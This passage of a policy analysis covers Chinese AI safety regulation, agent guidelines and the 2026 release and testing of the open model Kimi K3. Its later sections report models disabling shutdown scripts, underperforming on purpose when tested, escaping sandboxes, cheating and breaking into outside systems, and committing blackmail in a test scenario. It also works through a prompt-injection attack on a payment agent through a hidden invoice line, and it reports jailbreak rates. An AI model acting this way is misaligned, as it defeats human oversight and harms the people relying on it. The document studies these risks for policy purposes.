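It was more concrete about weapons, warning that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Mindgard later raised a similar danger about Kimi. It also described how AI could find software flaws and write malicious code. It recommended keeping sensitive weapons data out of training sets and better tracing of how people use AI systems, though tracing would not work for downloaded copies of a model.

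TC260 recommended registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach a certain threshold. This would have changed the filing system considerably by bringing very capable models to the regulator's attention whether or not they could influence public opinion.

Seven months later, in April 2025, the national standards authorities issued the chatbot standard without any of this. That is probably partly because TC260 based the standard on a technical document from February 2024, before the first framework existed, and wrote it mainly for services that could influence public opinion. Addressing the new concern about weapons would have required TC260 to develop another test when it was already finishing this one.

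The second framework came out on 15 September 2025. The Straits Times reported that the framework's loss-of-control scenario now begins with a sudden "leap" in intelligence, after which AI gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power. TC260 also added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, according to a later commentary on the CAC's website.

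*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a new appendix that puts human control first and recommends that people keep the final say at critical stages of an AI system. For extreme situations, the appendix suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control". If the model is open-weight, the developer's switch would stop only the copy that the developer runs.

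Sheehan and Singer also regard the second framework as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. It acknowledges that such models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'" and repeats the first framework's point that flaws in a base model can spread to everything built on it. The only remedy it proposes is to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. That remedy does not address criminals who deliberately retrain a model to remove its refusals.

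On weapons, the second framework added that extremist groups might obtain dangerous knowledge through retrieval, in which a model looks up documents and uses them in its answer. This weakens the main remedy carried over from the first framework, which was to remove dangerous material from the training data, because a model connected to a search tool may still find that material and explain it.

TC260 also introduced five grades of risk, from low to "extremely serious". *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists three factors that determine the grade: where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard. If that standard gives significant weight to intelligence, it could cover highly capable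 models that the filing rules miss.

Neither framework is binding, so Moonshot could have ignored the provisions on weapons without breaking a rule. DataGuidance's *Overview of AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* describes the first as neither a law nor a national standard. The CAC's announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls the second a "technical document".

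Sheehan and Singer still take the frameworks seriously, because China tends to turn guidance into standards quickly. In January 2025, four months after the first framework, TC260 had a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it, and the labelling standards were in force by September. Sheehan and Singer expect the second framework to influence Chinese regulators and developers more than foreign governments. They also think that Beijing still gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks, and that controlling political content will remain the priority.

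The record up to the end of 2025 supports both halves of that judgement. Labelling went from framework to enforceable rule in a year. The chatbot standard took effect less than seven weeks after the second framework, but it included no test for weapons. Labels were easier to regulate, since the deep synthesis rules already required them and regulators could measure the height of the letters. For loss of control, *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's CISS, found that Chinese specialists had no agreed definition. TC260 released a third framework in September 2026.

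### A low ranking for loss of control, and tests of coding models

CAICT published a 58-page report on AI safety on 24 November 2025, in which it ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind them. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, CAICT gave loss of control linked to artificial general intelligence a "medium-low priority", below data leaks by customer-service chatbots in certain industries. CAICT rated the potential harm from loss of control as very high but thought such an event unlikely in the near term.

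CAICT ranked the danger low but still called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Its method tends to rank rare disasters low, because a risk that has not yet materialised scores low on both likelihood and maturity, and those two scores can outweigh extreme severity. The ranking also depends on a forecast from late 2025, and AI agents have become far more capable since then. CAICT advises MIIT, so its ranking does not necessarily reflect the views of the CAC.

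The think tank took cyberattacks much more seriously. It tested 15 open-source coding models from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI for faulty code and for willingness to help attackers. It rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable.

In tests that asked for code in plain language, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. In 9.5% of cases, the output could cause real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of more advanced prompt attacks and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

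These results contrast with the 95% refusal mark in the national standard, although the percentages are not directly comparable because CAICT used different questions. Its testers attacked the models and found the kind of weakness that direct questions tend to miss. A state-affiliated body in China was therefore able and willing to test open models for dangerous uses eight months before Mindgard's work on Kimi, but developers did not have to pass its tests to publish a model.

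The November report also left out biological weapons, which Concordia AI found surprising because CAICT's president had publicly stressed their importance. CAICT observed that foreign safety tests tend to focus on frontier risks, while Chinese tests look more at compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. Three days later, the central government published a white paper on arms control that described the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals (those with both civilian and military uses) as "increasingly prominent". Its sections on biological and nuclear weapons did not mention AI.

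CAICT's blue book of January 2026 described risks still closer to the Kimi case. It warned that ordinary users could now jailbreak models with simple everyday language, so anyone could become an attacker. It added that simple safeguards around a service are hard to apply to open-source models, whose risks arise along a long chain of developers and users. On AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons, it said only that companies would struggle to calculate the probability. This is indeed difficult, which is a reason to measure what models can do before people misuse them.

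### The amended Cybersecurity Law

Amendments to China's national Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, adding an article on AI. The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure. It also commits the state to improving ethical rules, strengthening risk monitoring and assessment, and supervising AI safety.

The article gives regulators a stronger legal basis for future rules, since a statute ranks above the CAC's measures and TC260's standards. By itself it changes little for developers, because its commitments apply only to the state. It does not define a dangerous capability, require testing before release or mention open weights.

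Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a comprehensive AI law covering development, training, deployment and retirement. Zhou also proposed a later step, a "safety valve" that would let the State Council, China's cabinet, temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies. This power could stop a company from publishing a model's weights if officials recognised the danger before the upload. Zhou acknowledged that China's legal community had not agreed on whether the country needed a comprehensive AI law.

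## Guidelines for autonomous agents, May to September 2026

The CAC, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, jointly issued guidelines on AI agents on 8 May 2026. TC260 followed on 14 September with the third version of its safety framework, which has an appendix on agents. Neither document carries penalties of its own.

### Why a system that acts needs different rules

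A chatbot's answer usually does harm only after someone reads it and acts on it. An agent can send an email, delete a file or make a payment itself, and its user may find out only afterwards.

The existing tests are poorly suited to agents. The national standard for chatbots scores answers, but an agent could answer 1,000 questions perfectly and still send a confidential contract to the wrong address. Neither the contract nor the email would look like prohibited content. To find the fault, a tester has to give the agent a task, tools and access, then check what it does.

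The danger also depends on permissions. The same model can do far more damage with a company's bank login than with read-only access to a calendar. Agents also read text from strangers in web pages, emails and attachments. Language models process instructions and other text as a single stream and can't reliably tell them apart, so a stranger can hide a command in a document and the agent may obey it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

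A CAC official gave similar reasons for the May guidelines in an interview published in English as Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). The official said that agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions had led to privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over their behaviour. The government still wants agents to spread quickly, and aims for more than 70% adoption of agents, new smart devices and similar applications by 2027.

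### What the May guidelines cover

The full title is "Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents". The Opinions define agents as intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. Of the 38 numbered items, 19 describe uses the government wants to encourage, from factory scheduling to drafting court documents, and ten deal with safety and governance.

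Item 6 divides decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous decisions and have the final say over them. The agent must stay within what the user has authorised.

The guidelines don't assign any specific decisions to these groups. Geopolitechs asks whether an agent may make payments, delete files or email customers by itself, and companies designing products have to answer such questions without official help. The guidelines also don't specify when the user gets the final say. A right to reverse a decision is useful after an agent has moved a meeting, but much less useful after it has sent money abroad.

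Item 2 calls for better ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour. For example, a monitoring program might detect that an agent which normally opens ten files a day has opened thousands. It could then pause the agent, cut off its access and restore anything it had changed, although nobody can recall a leaked file.

The official wording is weaker than The Straits Times's report that the guidelines "require developers" to improve these abilities. Item 2, in a part on building up the technology, calls for the development of suitable tools without naming anyone who must build or use them. The Chinese original, which Sinocism prints beside its translation, names no one either.

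Item 8 lists the security risks: data poisoning, privacy leaks, algorithm tampering, system vulnerabilities and "loss of operational control". The last phrase has no definition. TC260's earlier frameworks used "loss of control" for a scenario in which AI gathers resources and seeks power. Here the phrase ends a list of ordinary security problems, so it probably refers to an agent that stops following its operator's limits, such as a purchasing agent that keeps ordering after someone tells it to stop.

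Item 9 calls for tighter security for access to the models, API calls and add-on tools that agents depend on. Item 10 is meant to prevent misuse such as automated attacks, privacy violations, false information and online fraud, partly by having people and software review an agent's actions together. The guidelines also include a warning about emotional dependence among children and older people, but they do not mention biological weapons.

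Geopolitechs observes that the guidelines do not centre on catastrophic risk, and attributes this to a widespread view among Chinese experts. These experts think the more alarming scenarios assume an agent with unlimited resources and permissions, whereas people can always cap its computing power and spending, restrict its access or shut it down.

This argument is sound for a payment agent with a low spending limit, but weaker for a capable agent that can get around its limits, as Kimi K3 did in August when it bypassed a British test sandbox. It also depends on somebody responsible setting the limits, which nobody can guarantee for a model that anyone can download.

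### Which provisions bind, and who would enforce them

The guidelines set no penalties and no date by which companies must comply. To punish a company that ignored them, an authority would need to use another law, such as the rules on personal data or cybersecurity. Many items direct officials to "study", "explore" or "encourage" something. The wording is firmest on the user's final say and the limits of authorisation.

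Item 11 comes closest to a system of enforcement. It divides agents by where people use them and what harm they could do:

- In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the regulator for the sector decide which uses to permit. They apply filing, testing and product recalls "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards".
- In lower-risk fields such as entertainment and office work, the guidelines rely on companies' assessments of their own compliance, information reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

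The first group could face a real test before release, but the item does not list the sectors or say that the test must come first. It also refers to other laws and standards, so how strict it is depends on what they require. Item 3 supports mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security, which could eventually supply the missing detail.

The three issuing bodies coordinate the work, and the CAC would share enforcement with sector regulators. The guidelines do not require everyday agents to be tested before release. They call only for research into agent security testing and for officials to "explore" an evaluation system.

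The older rules still apply, so a public agent that generates text for users in mainland China would normally need a filing under the 2023 measures. The tests for that filing would cover the text the agent generates, but not necessarily the actions it takes, such as using a bank login.

Item 14 has some bearing on Mindgard's unanswered emails. It encourages industry bodies to set up voluntary credit ratings for companies that make or distribute agents, and to take lawful disciplinary action against those that conceal information about defects. A low rating might embarrass a company that hid a warning. But failing to answer an email is not clearly concealment, and a company can decline to join a voluntary scheme.

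The zh-ai-community index *China AI Policy*, which runs to late October 2026, lists no later rule specifically on agents among its 40 official documents, but it may be incomplete.

### Agents in the third safety framework

TC260 prepared the September framework with research institutes and companies, under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released"). The parts not about agents belong to Beijing's wider response that month. The framework describes how agents can go wrong more specifically than the May guidelines do.

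TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives agents their own category of risk and a nine-page appendix titled "Agentic AI risk management framework". The category has four parts:

- identity and permissions, where an attacker steals an agent's credentials or impersonates it, or where the agent has more access than it needs;
- reasoning and planning, where the agent misunderstands the request, strays from the task or has its goal hijacked;
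- the use of tools, where an attacker takes over a tool, tampers with it or corrupts the data it returns;
- memory, where the agent keeps things it should not, remembers them wrongly, or stores false information that someone has planted.

This division follows the way an agent works. An agent acts under an identity, makes a plan, calls tools and stores the results, and each of these can fail even if the others work. A company could therefore use the list to decide what to check.

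Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explained the separate category for agents in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again"). Earlier internet rules mostly dealt with behaviour and information that had moved online from the physical world. With agents, actions taken online also affect the physical world.

TC260 also describes models that pursue a goal by breaking rules, taking permissions nobody gave them or deceiving their testers. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, performed worse on purpose when they noticed a test, or broke out of an isolated environment to improve their test scores and intruded into real outside systems. These cases undercut the argument that operators can always rely on quotas and an off switch. Four months after the May guidelines, TC260,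 which works under the CAC, was treating the failure of such limits as having already happened.

TC260 grades risks by setting, intelligence and scale, as it did in 2025. An agent's autonomy could count towards its intelligence, but its permissions are harder to classify. A fairly simple agent with access to payments may be more dangerous than a highly intelligent one with read-only access, and the grade would reflect this only if the assessor counted access as part of the setting.

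The framework gives separate safety guidance for developing models, building and deploying applications, running them and using them. Companies should build safety into every step from design to retirement, according to CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 focuses on"). Retirement is easy to overlook with agents, but if a company stops using one and forgets to cancel its login, an attacker may still be able to use the account.

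In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the bodies that prepared the framework, outlined a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, of a CAC data and technology centre, said in the report that safety guardrails, the rules and filters meant to stop a model or agent from misbehaving, still lacked regular professional testing and urgently needed it. The main protection against prompt injection therefore had no routine official test.

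The framework is guidance that companies can legally ignore, but Wen called it a yardstick that regulators can use when supervising them. A company that ignored it might therefore find it harder to defend itself after an accident.

### An office agent and a malicious invoice

Suppose a trading company gives an agent access to its email and payment system, and a clerk asks the agent to pay the week's invoices. One invoice arrives as an attachment with a line of white text on a white background, which the agent can read but the clerk cannot see. The line says the supplier has changed banks, gives a new account number and contains an instruction to forward the past month's correspondence to an outside address.

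If the injection works, the agent treats the line as part of its job. It changes the account, sends the money and forwards the emails. It may also save the new account number in its memory, and next month's payment would then go to the thief too, without another attack. All four of TC260's agent risks are present: the agent has more access than it needs, an outsider has hijacked its goal, its tools are working from false data, and its memory is corrupted.

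The table lists each provision of the two documents under the party best placed to carry it out, because the guidelines rarely specify who must act.

| Party | May guidelines | Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the agent | Build guardrails, attack detection and permission controls; develop tools to detect, block and reverse improper actions | Guard against injected commands, hijacked goals, compromised tools and corrupted memory; build safety in from the design stage |
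| Company that deploys it | Keep the agent within its authorisation; have people review and intercept risky actions; assess its own compliance | Avoid excessive permissions; keep actions traceable; set up internal rules and an emergency procedure |
| Clerk who uses it | Has a right to know what the agent decides, and the final say | Follow the guidance on safe use |

Most of the protection depends on how the deploying company carries out these general requests. The company could let the agent prepare payments but not send them, block payments to accounts not used before, or require approval before the agent emails outsiders. Any of these measures would limit the damage even if the developer's defences failed completely, and none requires a better model.

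The clerk's final say may offer less protection than it appears to. If the agent asks "Pay this week's 14 invoices?", the clerk will probably agree. The clerk would have no reason to object unless the question showed that one account number had changed and that the change came from the attachment. The guidelines do not specify what a user must see.

It is also debatable whether the agent exceeded its authorisation. The clerk told it to pay the supplier, and it treated the payment as one to the supplier. That instruction could be read as authorising only payments to the account on file, or whatever seemed necessary to finish the task. The guidelines do not settle who bears the loss either. Item 13 leaves rights and responsibilities largely to platform rules and user agreements, which companies write themselves.

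This agent would probably count as office software and face only self-assessment. A bank's agent that approved transfers for customers would more likely fall into the sensitive group, although it could fail in the same way.

### Many agents on one task

If the trading company instead uses a group of agents such as Kimi K3 Swarm, one agent might read the invoice and pass a summary to another, which makes the payment. The second agent never sees the invoice. It receives a plain instruction from an agent it has good reason to trust, so a filter that checks only outside documents would miss the command.

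Human review also becomes harder. If 50 agents make 20 decisions each, a user who wanted to check them all would have to review 1,000 decisions. The company would have to choose which ones to show the user, and a mistake could deny the user the final say on an important decision.

The May guidelines were in place when Moonshot released K3 in July. They mention groups of agents mainly as a technology to develop. Item 4 calls for research into agent identities, secure connections, payments and ways to resolve conflicts between agents. It also suggests exploring a registration platform that would record each agent's developer, deployment and capabilities. Such a register could help investigators work out which agent had acted and for whom, but the guidelines did not oblige Moonshot to register Swarm.

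Because Swarm is a general-purpose product, Moonshot would most likely have assessed its own compliance with the guidelines. To follow them, it would have had to keep the agents within the user's authorisation, but it would not have had to show anyone a test of how the agents behaved together. If Swarm had been put to a sensitive use, such as in a hospital, the health regulator would have been involved only in that use.

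TC260's third framework came out two months after K3, so it could not have guided the release. If it had come earlier, Moonshot could have used its four agent risks as a checklist for each agent in the group. The framework covers the dangers of machines acting together most directly under robots and other physical systems. These dangers include unexpected group behaviour and failures that spread from one machine to the next, both of which can also happen among software agents.

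The guidelines also encourage companies and universities to join open-source projects on agents. Anyone who builds a group of agents around Kimi's downloaded weights chooses their tools, their permissions and when a person must approve an action.

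## Kimi K3 and the missing check before release, July and August 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 on its chat site, in its coding and office products and through its API. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open model. The next largest, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open AI model*. Users could not download K3 yet, but Moonshot AI promised in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), to release the weights by 27 July. It also said a technical report would give further details of its evaluations.

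Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July on Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot published the technical report the same day, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). Outside researchers therefore had no time to study the report and raise objections before the weights were public.

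In its launch post, Moonshot attributed the 11-day wait to technical details it was working out with hosting companies and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. The wait could also have served as a safety check. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a podcast episode recorded during the wait, staff writer Lily Ottinger suggested that it might show Chinese labs thinking harder about dangerous capabilities.

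### Whether any Chinese authority tested K3 first

No public record shows that a Chinese authority tested K3 for frontier risk before the launch or before the weights came out. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a set of scenarios by the newsletter's staff, describes the release as coming "seemingly without close scrutiny". Two days after the launch, the Beijing Municipal Government publicised K3's size and performance in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026).

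The filing rules did not require such a test, and K3 may have reached the public under the filing of an older Kimi model. Carnegie researcher Matt Sheehan said in the ChinaTalk podcast episode *China's Mythos Moment* that companies do not file every new version. The official register lists far fewer models from DeepSeek and Alibaba than those companies host on GitHub and Hugging Face.

Officials may still have known a lot about K3. Sheehan said that the CAC is in constant contact with AI companies, and that a year or two earlier it called in their policy staff every week. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, said in the same episode that no Chinese company had ever released a model to the public without registering it or telling the authorities beforehand.

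ChinaTalk's own writers disagreed about how much regulators learn from this contact. Aqib Zakaria did not think regulators check what a model can do in cyberattacks or biology. Irene Zhang accepted that the written rules don't require it, but doubted that the CAC has no idea of a model's abilities before release. Both could be right, because an official who hears from Moonshot that K3 writes excellent code has learned something useful but still doesn't know whether K3 can break into a company's network. Finding that out requires testing, and Sheehan pointed out that China has no equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has spent years learning how to do it.

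Moonshot could have run such tests itself. After visiting several Chinese labs, including Moonshot, Ottinger had the impression that researchers short of computing power make their models only as safe as the law requires. That impression came from conversations and doesn't establish what Moonshot did with K3.

### The benchmark under MIIT

On 13 July, three days before K3's launch, a research centre under MIIT announced plans for a new safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the centre considered existing frameworks inadequate for complex safety problems. The centre was still recruiting companies and experts to help build the benchmark, with applications closing on 14 July, so the benchmark could hardly have been ready for K3.

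The plan covers six areas: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It also covers 31 risks in five categories. The national chatbot standard has the same number of each, so the centre probably reused its list, which omits weapons and cyberattacks.

The centre's proposed methods are more demanding than the standard's. It wants to combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, which feeds a system large numbers of altered inputs to find those that make it fail. One stated aim is to curb jailbreaks. Such tests might well show that Kimi can be pushed into answering requests it normally refuses, though not necessarily requests about weapons.

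The benchmark does not appear to be compulsory. Chen mentions no duty to take the test and no penalty for failing it. But the centre says it wants to support industry compliance, so companies may come to treat the benchmark as an expected step, much as they treat the recommended chatbot standard.

### What British and American testers found

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of K3's cyber skills on 23 July, four days before the weights were released. They ran only some of their tests because of the way K3 was hosted.

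The first test, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. An early stage is crashing V8. The last and most serious is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target's computer.

K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that had been the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks in June. K3 never reached the last stage, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

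For the second test, the institutes used The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5.

K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best models completed it in six and seven. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. UK AISI / CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Real networks are usually harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route that its designers had deliberately left open.

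The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. K3 attempted every attack despite its safeguards. A criminal might therefore do better with K3 than with a higher-scoring American model that refuses to help.

AISI had also reported on 17 July that open models trailed the best closed models on cyber skills by as little as four months, compared with its estimate of six to ten months the year before. On simulated network attacks, the gap was about seven months. *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter from the Australian think tank ASPI, adds that both open models in the study were Chinese, and that testers got past DeepSeek's refusals by asking again a few times. AISI worried that defenders would have only a "short window" before similar skills circulated without safeguards.

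The joint assessment did not cover biology, so it is not evidence about the weapons advice that Mindgard obtained from Kimi in the same month. It does show that a government can test a new model quickly, since two institutes with experienced staff produced useful results within a week of the launch. That was soon enough to inform a decision about releasing the weights, but no authority was responsible for making one.

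### How K3 got out of a sandbox

On 6 August the American company Frontier Security announced that K3 had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computer environment for testing models. K3 had found a way to reach information outside the sandbox.

Frontier Security ran the test independently, using sandbox software that Britain's AISI wrote and offers free to anyone, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2026). A representative of AISI told Bloomberg that the institute had no part in the test. Some coverage left this unclear. The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshots AI model breaks out of testing environment researchers say* accurately described the sandbox as developed by the British institute, but this could suggest a government test.

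AISI's representative also said that the tool had no "inherent vulnerability", that the problem came from how Frontier Security had configured it, and that the company had offered no evidence for its claims. If AISI is right, K3 got out through an opening the testers had left by mistake. That would make the escape less impressive technically, but K3 would still have left an environment meant to contain it. People who run downloaded models will make similar mistakes, and most of them know less about security than Frontier Security does.

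Yaron Singer, the company's founder, told Bloomberg that K3 lacked guardrails and that this made it "a very good hacking model". The joint assessment supports his claim about guardrails, since K3 attempted every kind of attack the testers asked for. It gives less support to his claim about K3's hacking ability, because the leading American models were much better at the same tasks.

Those American models had worse escapes that summer than K3, which did not try to breach other companies' websites. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported that models had escaped test environments, and some of these models then broke into outside organisations' systems. AISI reported in July that every model it tested on cyber tasks had tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI defined cheating as taking a forbidden or out-of-bounds action to reach the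 goal.

### A small audit of K3 with and without its filter

Ajay Agarwal of Anzen Research published an audit of K3 on 10 August. The study was small and done by one person, who asked the model single questions and gave it no tools. Language models did most of the scoring. Moonshot's own service had a filter and let the model reason before answering, but Agarwal ran the official weights without either.

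With the filter on Moonshot's service, K3 declined 98% of unsafe requests and 70% of harmless ones. Without it, K3 declined 86.5% of unsafe requests and 4% of harmless ones. Agarwal concludes that the figures for the service mostly measure the filter. A refusal rate from a filtered service can therefore be a poor guide to how the downloaded model behaves. The 86.5% would fall short of the 95% mark in China's chatbot standard, although the two tests use different questions.

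In a fictional scenario that gave it the chance, K3 committed blackmail in 4 of 100 runs on Moonshot's service. With the filter removed and reasoning switched off, the rate was 22% to 26%, depending on how Agarwal scored it. The audit made both changes together, so either or both could explain the increase. DeepSeek's V4-Pro committed blackmail in 98% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. K3's output also often mentioned that it was being tested, so the model may behave differently in ordinary use.

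K3 answered 88.9% of questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge that could help with weapons. OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 85%. K3's score suggests that its refusals, more than any lack of knowledge, prevent users from getting answers to such questions, but it does not show that K3 could guide someone through laboratory work.

### The argument over testing before release

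A developer can neither recall published weights nor monitor their use. Supporters of pre-release testing therefore argue that the last good time to check a model for dangerous abilities is before the upload. After K3's release, The Wire China (2026) wrote that limits on open-weight models "may now be necessary".

The other side's best example was a July break-in at Hugging Face, the site that hosts Kimi's weights. OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and used it to escape. They reached a machine with an internet connection, broke into Hugging Face's servers and stole the answers to their test, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026).

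Hugging Face then tried to analyse the intrusion with a closed American model, but the model's safeguards treated questions about the attack as a request to hack and blocked them. It instead used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. Schneier writes in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that some American companies have special access to the restricted abilities, but that Hugging Face probably did not qualify because of its French origins.

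Researchers have a similar problem. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026), Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, says that some companies give special access to people who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Open models give these academics another way to do their work.

This example is good evidence against banning Chinese open models or making every model refuse all security questions, but weaker evidence against testing models before release. Hugging Face benefited because GLM-5.2 was available in July, and a few weeks of tests before its release would not have changed that. The example would count against testing only if the tests led a government to withhold the model permanently or delay it so long that defenders had to work without it.

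Xu argued that the size of these models limits the danger, because few people have the computers to run K3, and that governments could ask the companies that rent out such computers to watch for abuse. Zakaria estimated that running K3 takes about a dozen specialised chips, costing perhaps a couple of million dollars. That rules out most individuals but not a criminal group or a hostile state, and Sheehan named North Korea as one actor with both the skill and the money. Xu's proposal would still help against attackers who rent their computers, if the rental companies cooperate.

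Xu also argued that a model good at finding flaws is equally good at helping people fix them. Much then depends on whether attackers or defenders use it first. Sheehan regularly asks friends in cybersecurity about this, and most lean towards the view that a chaotic period will end once people have patched existing software and learned to write safer code. If they are right, even a short delay before release would help somewhat, because it would give banks and hospitals time to fix their systems.

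Patching is often slow, however. Ottinger mentioned serious bugs in Microsoft's code that had been reported but stayed unpatched for eight years before attackers used them. A two-month delay would not have helped there. A delay would help most if the developer gave early access to the organisations with the most to lose and they had the staff to act on what they found.

### Three scenarios for Beijing

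ChinaTalk published three scenarios for how Beijing would handle GLM 6, an invented Chinese model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos. Anthropic had at first shared Mythos only with selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before others exploited them.

In "let it rip", Z.ai posts the weights within hours of the launch. Security specialists soon discover that GLM 6 can find unknown flaws in software, but nobody can take it back. Beijing tolerates the damage because Chinese AI is winning customers worldwide. It then introduces stricter licensing, with checks on later models' cyber skills.

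In "Glasswing with Chinese characteristics", Z.ai warns the CAC about a model it has built. Ministries and state companies such as State Grid get the model first and repair their own systems, while China's intelligence service uses it to look for weaknesses abroad. No official wants to be blamed for a later attack, so the evaluation drags on. The public eventually gets a weakened open version and paid access through an API.

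In the "black box" scenario, the state learns of GLM 6 early and keeps the full model for itself. Z.ai may release only a version with much weaker cyber capabilities, and the government uses the full model against less prepared countries.

The four writers gave these odds:

| Writer | Let it rip | Glasswing with Chinese characteristics | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
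| Aqib Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily Ottinger | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |

The odds are informed guesses, and they vary widely between the writers. K3's release roughly followed the first scenario, though K3 was less capable than Mythos and its weights came out after 11 days instead of a few hours. Zakaria said the first scenario seemed more likely to him after K3 arrived "without any fuss" and after the statements on openness at that month's AI conference in Shanghai, where Xi Jinping spoke. Schneider thought the security services would object once a model could help China's enemies hack its government. Zhang pointed to China's long history of secret strategic projects and argued that a model is easier to hide than a mine or a factory.

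The second and third scenarios both require officials to learn what the model can do before it comes out. In ChinaTalk's versions, they find out from the company or from their own testers, but China had no public system for either when K3 was released. Sheehan expects the CAC to begin by adding cyber tests to the existing filing procedure. He saw an early sign of this in July, when a CAC campaign led the Chinese developer MiniMax to add safeguards against generating malicious code. To catch a model like K3, the CAC would also have to run these tests on each major release, and on weights that a company posts without offering a service.

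Developers did not seem to expect the third path. Around the time of the Shanghai conference, leaders of Chinese labs said the government had not pressed them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). However, Reuters had reported on 7 July that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced models.

### The case for testing every model alike

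Officials in Washington responded to K3 by accusing Moonshot of training it on the output of an Anthropic model, which Moonshot denied. They also considered restrictions on Chinese models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) instead proposes safety tests for all models, whatever their country of origin and whether or not their weights are public. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. A model would have to pass before its developer could offer it in the United States, and testing would continue afterwards.

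Just Security argues that China can hardly call it unfair for an American agency to examine Chinese models, because any foreign company must satisfy the CAC before offering a model to the Chinese public. The article makes this point in response to the objection that Beijing would never allow such examinations. The joint assessment of K3 also suggests that these tests are practical, though a full programme would need many more of them. In the long term, the article would prefer a neutral international agency whose results every government would accept.

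Chatham House likewise argues that governments should worry more about what a model can do than where it comes from. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face ran on American chips in an American data centre, and a ban on Chinese models would not have stopped them.

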